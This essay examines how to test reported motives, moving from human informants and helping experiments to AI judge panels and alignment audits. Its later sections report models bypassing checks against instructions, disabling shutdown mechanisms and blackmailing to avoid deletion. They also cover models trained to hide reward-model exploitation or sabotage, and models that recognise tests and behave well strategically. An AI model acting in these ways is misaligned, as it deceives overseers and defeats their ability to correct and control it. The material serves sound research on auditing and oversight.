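Direct observation provides better evidence. In 2009, De Los Reyes and colleagues reported on 327 preschool children whom researchers had watched with a parent and with an unfamiliar adult. Children reported as disruptive only by their parents tended to be disruptive with the parent, and those reported only by their teachers tended to be disruptive with the unfamiliar adult. So at least some of the disagreement reflected real differences in how the children behaved. Other disagreement surely comes from error, since an exhausted parent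 may exaggerate and a teacher with thirty pupils may overlook a quiet, anxious one.

Averaging reports that disagree can destroy useful information. If a parent rates a child's defiance at 8 out of 10 and the teacher rates it at 2, the average suggests a moderately defiant child, which fits neither adult's observations. If newcomers find Ruth patient and her peers find her curt, a reader learns more from those two reports than from the conclusion that she is fairly pleasant.

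When a psychologist needs a single score, informants who differ can be an advantage. Helena Kraemer and colleagues proposed in 2003 that researchers choose informants who see the person in contrasting settings and from contrasting viewpoints, so that the effects of both partly cancel. Bridget Makol and colleagues tried this in 2020 with reports of social anxiety from teenagers, their parents and unfamiliar peers. The combined score was better than a simple average at predicting how anxious the teenagers appeared in social tasks.

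The formula for averages shows why contrast can help. Five informants, each with a validity of .4, whose ratings correlate at only .05 would have a combined validity of about .82, higher than if their errors were independent. But people who know nothing about Ruth would also disagree, so an employer can't pick good informants by looking for disagreement.

### Scoring informants without an answer key

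Anthropologists often don't know the right answers to their questions, or who does. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) presents a model that estimates both from the pattern of agreement among informants. The University of Manchester's *What is Cultural Consensus Analysis?* compares this to losing the answer key to a test and recovering it from the students' answers.

The model assumes that each question has one right answer for the whole group. It also assumes that informants answer independently, so they match only when they know the answer or happen to guess alike. Finally, it assumes that any given informant is as likely to know the answer to one question as to another, so nobody is an expert on some questions and ignorant about the rest.

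In the simplest true-or-false version, an informant knows the answer with probability D, called competence, and otherwise guesses as if by tossing a coin. If two informants give the same answer to a share m of the questions, then

m = ½ + ½D₁D₂, which gives D₁D₂ = 2m − 1.

Agreement between informants can show which of them knows more when there are at least three. Suppose Colin, Priya and Tom answer a long list of questions about which colleagues Ruth has helped. Colin and Priya match on 86% of them, Colin and Tom on 72.5%, and Priya and Tom on 70%. The products of each pair's competences are therefore .72, .45 and .40. Multiplying the two products that involve Colin and dividing by the third gives the square of his competence, .72 × .45 / .40 = .81, so his competence is .9. The same calculation gives .8 for Priya and .5 for Tom.

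The model then gives more weight to the answers of competent informants. If Colin says that Ruth helped someone and the other two say she didn't, a simple vote goes against him two to one, but under the model the probability that he is wrong is only about 59%.

Inferring accuracy from agreement depends on the sources being independent. Suppose Colin and Priya both believe a rumour that Ruth refuses to help people from the sales team, and answer accordingly, while Tom answers from a diary he kept of whom she helped. Colin and Priya will match each other more closely than either matches Tom, so a model that rates sources by their agreement will treat them as experts and Tom as ignorant, and favour their answers over his. Researchers usually check that a single pattern accounts for most of the agreement, but this check won't reveal the problem, because a shared mistake also produces a single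 pattern.

Many anthropological questions don't have this problem. If a researcher wants to know what a village considers a suitable wedding present, the villagers' shared belief is the right answer. But Ruth's motive doesn't depend on what her office believes about it.

### Panels of AI judges

A developer who distrusts a single AI judge can ask several and take a majority vote. Judges tend to rate their own answers higher, so a panel of different models seems sensible, but it works only if the models make different mistakes.

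Different language models often make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with an expected 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but accurate models also tended to share errors even when they came from different companies.

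When one of these models graded another's work, it gave too much credit to models less accurate than itself, because it accepted any wrong answer that it would have given too.

To measure what a panel is worth, researchers calculate how many independent judges would provide as much information:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. The expression resembles the one for informants, but r was the correlation between ratings, which rises when informants are accurate. Here, independent judges have a φ of 0 however accurate they are, and a panel of k independent judges is worth k.

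In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already judged each of the 1,000 pairs, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct. The models' errors correlated at .39, so the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Its majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single model (71.8%) and far below the 94% that Kohli estimated for independent judges. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with 36.9% when at least one model disagreed. Unanimity was therefore informative, but independent judges would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

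Kohli also tried a statistical method that, like the consensus model, estimates each judge's error rates without an answer key. It scored 70.7%, slightly worse than a simple vote. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Some of the supposed errors may have been reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, on which the hundred people had also disagreed. But even on the 179 clearest pairs, the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges.

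Newer models do not seem to have solved the problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested several panels by asking them which answer was better in each of 400 pairs.

| Panel | Average accuracy of a judge | Correlation between errors | Worth in independent judges | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | .20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
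| Three Gemini models | 87% | .42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | .56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All eleven | 78% | .19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models come from different companies, yet they provided less independent evidence than the three Gemini models did. They were still the most accurate panel, which is a reason for developers not to add weak judges merely for variety. On 300 pairs about safety, their average accuracy fell to 71%, and their combined vote did worse, at 68%.

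Mistakes in the answer key could partly explain the high correlation between the best judges. If a judge matches the key on 92% of questions and 3% of the key's answers are wrong, more than a third of the judge's apparent errors may be correct answers, which other good judges will also give. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random mistakes to the key hardly changed the correlation for the small models, but those models already made so many errors that a few more would make little difference.

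Similarly, in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, and the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. Unlike voting, though, finding the best model requires some questions with known answers.

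*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions correlated at .77 on average, compared with a typical .1 to .3 for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event makes nearly every forecaster wrong in the same direction. The human figure comes from other research, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

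All these tests used questions with accepted answers, but a panel judging an agent's motives usually has no accepted answer to check against. GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents whose transcripts it read. If Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 do the same, which nobody seems to have tested, all three could agree that a deceptive agent meant no harm. An investigator could test this by giving the three models transcripts of agents whose aims are already known and counting how often they make the same mistake. If they often do, a record the agent could not edit, such as a log from the system it entered, would be better evidence than a fourth model's opinion of the same transcript.

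## How can a reported motive be tested?

Colin thinks Ruth stays late because she wants a promotion, and her husband thinks she does it out of kindness. To test these explanations, Colin has to list the motives she might have, find a situation in which they would lead to different actions, and see what she does. More opinions will not show why she stays if they come from people who have seen the same ordinary evenings, when either motive would lead her to stay.

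His list should include motives that nobody has mentioned yet. For example, Ruth may help mainly to end her own discomfort at sitting near someone who is struggling.

| Situation | If she is kind | If she wants a promotion | If she wants to end her discomfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| A newcomer is stuck at the next desk, and the head of department will hear who helped | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| The newcomer is at the next desk, but the head of department won't hear | Helps | Goes home | Helps |
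| The newcomer emails from another building, and the head of department will hear | Helps | Helps | Goes home |
| The newcomer emails from another building, and the head of department won't hear | Helps | Goes home | Goes home |

Colin has mostly watched Ruth in the first situation, where he can learn nothing about her motive. The last situation is the most useful, because she is likely to help there only if she is kind. Suppose that 60% of kind people would help, since some would be tired or have a train to catch, and that 10% of people with either of the other motives would. The odds that Ruth is kind would then rise sixfold if she helped and fall by a little over half if she went home.

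### Taking Elaine's place

The psychologist Daniel Batson used this method to study why people help when they feel sympathy for someone. Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, argue that this feeling, which they call empathy, produces a motive whose ultimate goal, wanted for itself and not as a means to something else, is the other person's benefit. According to the main rival theory, people help in order to stop the unpleasant feeling they get from watching someone suffer.

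The two theories predict different behavior when someone can easily leave, because leaving ends the unpleasant sight but doesn't help the person in need.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* describes how Batson and colleagues tested this in 1981. Students watched what they thought was a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks. Elaine was an actress, and the broadcast was a recording. She explained that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks, and the experimenter asked the student watching to take her place.

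The researchers told some students that if they refused to take the shocks, they would have to watch eight more rounds, and told others that they could leave. To vary empathy, they gave each student a questionnaire, supposedly filled in by Elaine, that showed values and interests either very like the student's own or very different. The table shows how many students agreed.

| | Easy to leave | Hard to leave |
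|---|---|---|
| Low empathy | 18% | 64% |
| High empathy | 91% | 82% |

Most students with little empathy for Elaine helped when refusing meant watching her get more shocks, but few helped when they could easily leave. This is consistent with wanting to relieve their own distress. Most students with high empathy helped in both situations, as they would if they wanted Elaine's suffering to stop. Each group had only 11 students, so the 9-point difference in the bottom row is one student. The difference between the two groups who could easily leave is much larger. In those groups, 10 of the 11 students with high empathy helped, compared with 2 of the 11 with little empathy.

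Batson and colleagues ran six experiments on this question, and all but one showed the same pattern. In the exception, they told students that the shocks would be clearly painful, and even students with high empathy tended to leave if they could. Batson had expected this, because a person can care about Elaine and care more about avoiding severe pain. This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since someone could explain away any refusal to help in the same way.

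Other psychologists objected that leaving the room may not bring relief. Someone who feels deeply for Elaine may expect to keep thinking about her at home, in which case helping is the only way to feel better. In 2009, Eric Stocks and colleagues therefore varied how easily people expected to forget the person in need. Empathy led to helping even when people expected to forget easily, which counts against the objection.

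### Is it selfish to help someone close?

In 1997, Cialdini, Brown and colleagues offered a different explanation in *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship*. People feel most empathy for those they are close to, and they may also see part of themselves in those people, a feeling the researchers called oneness. If so, the help they give is partly help for themselves. To measure oneness, the researchers asked people to choose among pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees, and to rate how far they would use the word "we" for themselves and the other person.

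In the first of three studies, 90 students thought of a near stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a family member, and imagined that this person had just lost their flat. The students chose how much help to offer and rated their feelings. The smallest options were no help and a guide to local flats. Across the three studies, empathy no longer predicted how much help people offered once the researchers accounted for oneness.

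Batson and colleagues replied in the same year that these studies had several flaws in their methods. They ran two experiments designed to avoid the flaws, with three measures of how far people merged themselves with the other person, and empathy still clearly led to more help. Cialdini's first study also has a weakness, because empathy, oneness and the duty to help all rise as the relationship gets closer, from stranger to sister. Researchers can't easily separate the three by statistical adjustment, and whichever they measured best will tend to look responsible.

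Even if a feeling of oneness with someone does cause helping, it is doubtful that this makes the help selfish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the helper acts for her own sake in the relevant sense only if she believes the other person is literally herself. A woman who picks two heavily overlapping circles to represent herself and her homeless brother still knows that he is the one who needs a home.

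Cialdini and colleagues made a better criticism of Batson's general approach. Batson's group had tested selfish motives such as distress, guilt, sadness and fear of disapproval one at a time, each in a different situation. Guilt might be absent in the experiment that ruled it out but present in the one that ruled out sadness. A good experiment should therefore exclude several rival motives at once, as in the last row of Ruth's table.

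An experiment also can't exclude a motive that nobody has thought of. The encyclopedia's example is fear of divine punishment. Batson's group took care that students could refuse to help without anyone finding out, but a student who believed in an all-knowing God would not have felt unobserved. Batson's experiments make genuine concern for others more likely but don't prove it. A 2018 study by William McAuliffe and colleagues with 680 participants confirmed that empathy increases helping, which matters because the early samples were small. But this result doesn't help much in choosing between the theories, since most of them predict it.

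### Rewarding honest answers

It takes a lot of work to arrange situations like these, so researchers have also tried to make people's reports more honest. In 2004, Drazen Prelec of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed a way of paying for honesty when nobody can check the answers, which he called the Bayesian truth serum. Each person answers a question and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. Their own answer then earns

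score = log (share who gave that answer / average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean. People also earn points for accurate predictions. An answer pays well if it is more common than the group predicted.

The rule relies on people treating their own case as evidence about others. A woman who helps newcomers for the sake of her career will usually think this motive is more common than her colleagues do. She therefore expects the group to underestimate how common it is, so she expects to do best by admitting to it. For the same reason, someone who helps out of kindness expects to do best by saying so.

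Suppose a firm asks 100 people whether they help mainly for their careers. Thirty say yes and predict that 30% will say yes, while seventy say no and predict 17%. The geometric averages of their predictions are about 20% for yes and 79% for no. Each answer's score is the natural logarithm of its actual share divided by its average predicted share, so each yes scores log(30/20), or about .40, and each no scores about -.12. Those who help mainly for their careers gained by admitting it. The others did worse this time, but their own estimates gave them no reason to expect that.

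In 2012, Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec tried this on more than 2,000 American psychologists, asking whether they had used various dubious research methods. For some of the psychologists, the size of a donation to charity depended on their scores. In this group, 22.5% admitted stopping data collection early because they had got the result they wanted, compared with 15.6% of the rest, and 1.7% admitted faking data, compared with 0.6%. For several milder practices, the two groups' admission rates were almost the same.

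People who admit to more aren't necessarily being more truthful. Ray Weaver and Prelec ran a more convincing test in 2013. They asked people whether they recognised various names, some of them invented, and people claimed to recognise fewer of the invented names when the Bayesian truth serum determined their pay.

The method needs a large group of people who have broadly similar beliefs and expect one another to be honest. Most participants also have to trust that the method rewards honesty, because few could work through the formula. And since it rewards people for reporting what they believe, if Ruth has deceived herself about her motive, it would reward her for repeating the mistake.

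### Protecting honest answers

Randomised response, which Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, protects people from the consequences of an honest answer. In a simple version, each person secretly tosses a coin. On heads, they say yes whatever the truth is, and on tails they answer honestly. If p is the share of people who have the secret, then

share who say yes = ½ + ½p.

Suppose 200 employees are asked, "Have you ever helped a newcomer only because a manager was watching?" Each tosses a coin in private, says yes on heads, and answers honestly on tails, so nobody can tell which yes answers are admissions. If 120 say yes, about 100 of them threw heads. The other 20 are honest admissions from the 100 or so who threw tails, so p, the share of employees who have done this, is about 20%.

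Because the coin adds chance variation, the firm would need about six times as many people to get as precise an estimate as it would from honest answers to a direct question. The coin's protection is also incomplete. Someone with the secret always says yes and someone without it says yes half the time, so a yes doubles the odds that a person has the secret. A no rules the secret out, which tempts people to say no even after throwing heads.

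Tests of randomised response have had mixed results. Gerty Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues reviewed the research in 2005. In the six studies where the researchers knew the truth about each person, an average of 38% of people gave false answers under randomised response, compared with 42% in ordinary face-to-face interviews. Bryn Rosenfeld, Kosuke Imai and Jacob Shapiro found in 2016 that randomised response came closer than direct questions to the official result of a Mississippi vote on abortion. But in a 2018 online experiment by Marc Höglinger and Ben Jann, where the researchers could check who had cheated at a dice game, it did no better than direct questions.

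Neither technique would help Colin much. The truth serum needs many people to answer the same question, and randomised response estimates how common a motive is without revealing who has it.

### Running the same situation again

Researchers can put a language model through the same situation hundreds of times, changing one detail at a time. They can't do this with a person, so tests that distinguish between possible motives are much easier to carry out on models.

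*If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a test on Kimi K2 Thinking. The model had to add an automatic check for one type of mistake to a code library, then save one small file. The library was already full of such mistakes, so the new check blocked the file. In 13% of runs, the model went against its instructions and bypassed the check instead of correcting the mistakes. It often remarked in its reasoning traces that correcting them would be a lot of work.

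Kimi may have been avoiding work, or it may have misunderstood and thought it should leave the mistakes alone. It cheated less when there were fewer mistakes to correct, as expected if it was avoiding work. If it had misunderstood, it should sometimes have recommended leaving the mistakes when the researchers described the same task as someone else's, but it never did. These results are good evidence for what the researchers call laziness, meaning only a tendency to cheat more as the work increases.

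They then tested whether Kimi knew that the developer would disapprove of the workaround. They let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, expecting that if it knew, it would choose a narrow review that would miss the workaround. Kimi did not choose a narrow review more often when it had cheated. But the choice may have confused it, or it may have recognised the test, so this is only weak evidence that it did not know the developer would disapprove.

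The same article lists ten alarming acts by models for which closer study suggested more innocent explanations. In one case, models had disabled a mechanism that would shut them down, apparently to preserve themselves. The behaviour disappeared when researchers made clear that the instruction to allow shutdown took priority over the task. In another, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people who were about to delete it. It did this in 86% of runs, but in only 18% after researchers removed a one-sentence instruction to consider what its situation implied for its goals.

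These examples are useful warnings against inferring a motive directly from an act, as Jones and Harris's readers did with essays. But they were chosen to make that point, so they don't show how often an alarming act has an innocent cause. Some of the explanations also aren't very reassuring. The 18% still needs explaining, and in one case that the article counts as benign, Claude Mythos Preview took risks because it was too eager to finish the user's task.

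### Finding a disposition that someone planted

The correct answer wasn't known in any of these tests. To find out whether a method of investigation works, researchers train a disposition into a model, called a planted disposition, and see whether investigators who don't know what it is can find it.

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known test of this kind in 2025. Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second program that scores its answers in place of a human judge. Marks's team gave their model invented documents describing 52 flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained it to exploit many of these flaws and to hide that it was doing so. The model also began to exploit flaws it had only read about, which suggests a general tendency to please reward models rather than just a collection of habits.

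Four teams had three days to work out what was wrong with the model. The three that could examine its internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only exchange messages with it, failed. Because the fourth team lacked both kinds of access, the contest can't show which mattered more. The training data may also have made the task unrealistically easy, because it included documents that described the flaws in detail.

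In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a similar model that anyone can study. When questioned, it would at first explain that it added film recommendations to its answers because reward models scored them highly. After they trained it to hide this motive, it almost never gave this explanation, even when the questioner already knew the motive. But one pattern in its internal activity still appeared whenever it exploited a flaw in the reward models, for example by writing that July has 31.0 days.

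Human teams can play such a game only once, because after that they know the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an AI agent played Marks's game many times. It found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and often stuck with its first theory. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. The agent needed tools for reading the model's internal activity and searching the training data. The researchers had used this game while developing the agent, so it would probably do worse on an unfamiliar one.

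*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for uncovering planted behaviours in 56 models. Each model had one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, deferring to them when they were wrong, or quietly favouring Russia's interests. The researchers had also trained the models not to confess. An investigating agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, sometimes with an extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. The agent succeeded if any guess was right.

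| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus results from an automatic series of behavioural tests | 30.9% |
| Conversation, plus a helper model that wrote many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus a change to internal activity meant to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

Conversation worked mainly because the models revealed their dispositions through their behaviour. A model that flatters everyone will flatter the investigator too, even if it denies doing so. The behavioural tests raised the number of runs that detected deference to users from 17 to 41 out of 64. But they cut the number that detected a concern for animals from 60 to 37, because the agent spent its time following up the test results instead of exploring.

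On average, the five tools that read or altered internal activity did about as well as ordinary conversation, but they were more useful on some models. For example, attempts to find one model's hostility to AI regulation succeeded 1 time in 16 with conversation alone and 14 times in 16 with a tool that describes internal activity in words. However, a tool that had the helper model write varied openings did slightly better, succeeding 15 times in 16.

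The agent's success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted a behaviour. Averaged over tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model, which had learned its behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded in only 22.2% on the hardest type, which had learned from examples and had stronger training against confessing. A developer who tested a method only on the easiest type would overestimate how well the method works.

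*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic trained three models to sabotage the company's own work, then ran its usual checks on them and on two harmless models. A human researcher who didn't know which were which correctly identified all five within two hours. The automated auditor had clearly exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had detected sabotage by the other two in individual conversations, but lost this evidence when it summarised about 2,100 conversations. The researcher found it by reading the conversations with the worst scores. None of the saboteurs had learned to hide, so this was a fairly easy test.

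### Investigating after an incident

On 28 July 2026, METR's *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents* proposed a way to apply these methods when an AI agent has done something seriously wrong (summarised in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). Investigators would first establish what the agent did, under what conditions and with what reasoning, including whether it deceived anyone and whether it would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause, asking whether particular training had rewarded similar behaviour, and assess whether the developer's planned remedy would remove that cause.

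Independent researchers would need to run the models themselves and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They could then change one feature at a time, such as whether the model's work has to pass a scorer, to distinguish between possible motives, as the tests on Kimi did.

Investigators would trace the behaviour to its source by using another language model to search the training records for similar episodes. If they found many, they could remove them, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour disappeared. This ablation test would give much stronger evidence than finding the episodes, since a model could have been trained on thousands of them without learning anything from them. But retraining a large model is very expensive, so investigators would probably have to repeat only part of the training, or use a smaller model that might behave differently.

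METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack took six days and did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, so developers would have to choose which ones to investigate fully.

An exact rerun also requires good records. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* recommends that developers keep at least the full message history and copies of the files the agent was working on. Even these records can't restore an outside website as it was during the original run. A language model could imitate the website's replies, but the agent might notice they were fake.

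### When the model suspects a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, as one of Anthropic's saboteur models did during the audit. When a supposed employee pressed it to release a model without permission, it refused, reasoning that the request might be a trap and that refusing could earn it trust and more freedom for sabotage later. An auditor who saw only the refusal would have counted it as good behaviour. This test can't distinguish a loyal model from a disloyal one that suspects a trap, because both will refuse.

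In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use, using 1,000 conversations and records of agents' work drawn from both. Given one example of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. In the same year, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected a test in about 13% of conversations with Anthropic's automated auditor. When Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with this suspicion, the model behaved somewhat worse in some tests. Newer models are more capable and probably better at recognizing tests, and a model may suspect a test without saying so.

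If a model would misbehave in 20% of real cases, but recognises 60% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, an auditor will see misbehaviour in only 8% of tests. Tests can also overstate how badly a model behaves in real use. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* cites research in which Gemini models recognised that a situation was testing for a particular bad act and deliberately performed it, apparently playing along. Another study found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often treated such situations as puzzles or as simulations without consequences.

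Researchers can make tests more realistic, for instance by basing them on real work. They can also vary how obvious the test is. If a model behaves equally well whether the situation is plainly artificial or looks real, it is less likely to be behaving well because it recognises a test.

### Easier targets and uncertain readings

Success with planted dispositions may not carry over to those that arise by accident. *AuditBench* cites research by Julian Minder and colleagues showing that narrow extra training leaves a small, readable trace in a model's internal activity. A disposition that developed gradually throughout training might leave no such trace. Investigators also usually know that a planted disposition exists, while an auditor of a new model doesn't know whether there is one to find and has to decide when to stop looking. Planted dispositions may be harder to find in one respect,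 because the researchers in these studies trained most of their models to deny them, and accidental ones might not come with such training.

Readings of internal activity need checking like any other report. The pattern that appeared when the replicated model wrote "31.0 days" also appeared, in the original model, in text about chemistry and machine learning, so seeing it in an unfamiliar model would not be enough to conclude that the model was exploiting a reward model. The researchers found the pattern by looking at examples of the planted behaviour, and they acknowledge they don't know whether it would have led an investigator to the secret.

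Changing a model's internal activity can mislead investigators too. In *AuditBench*, a change meant to make models more honest often made them confess to faults they didn't have, which sent the investigating agent after false leads. To check such a method, researchers have to test it on models with and without the disposition and count the false alarms. They can also suppress an internal pattern they suspect of causing a behaviour and see whether the behaviour stops. If the model still adds chocolate to its recipes, for example, the pattern was probably not the cause.
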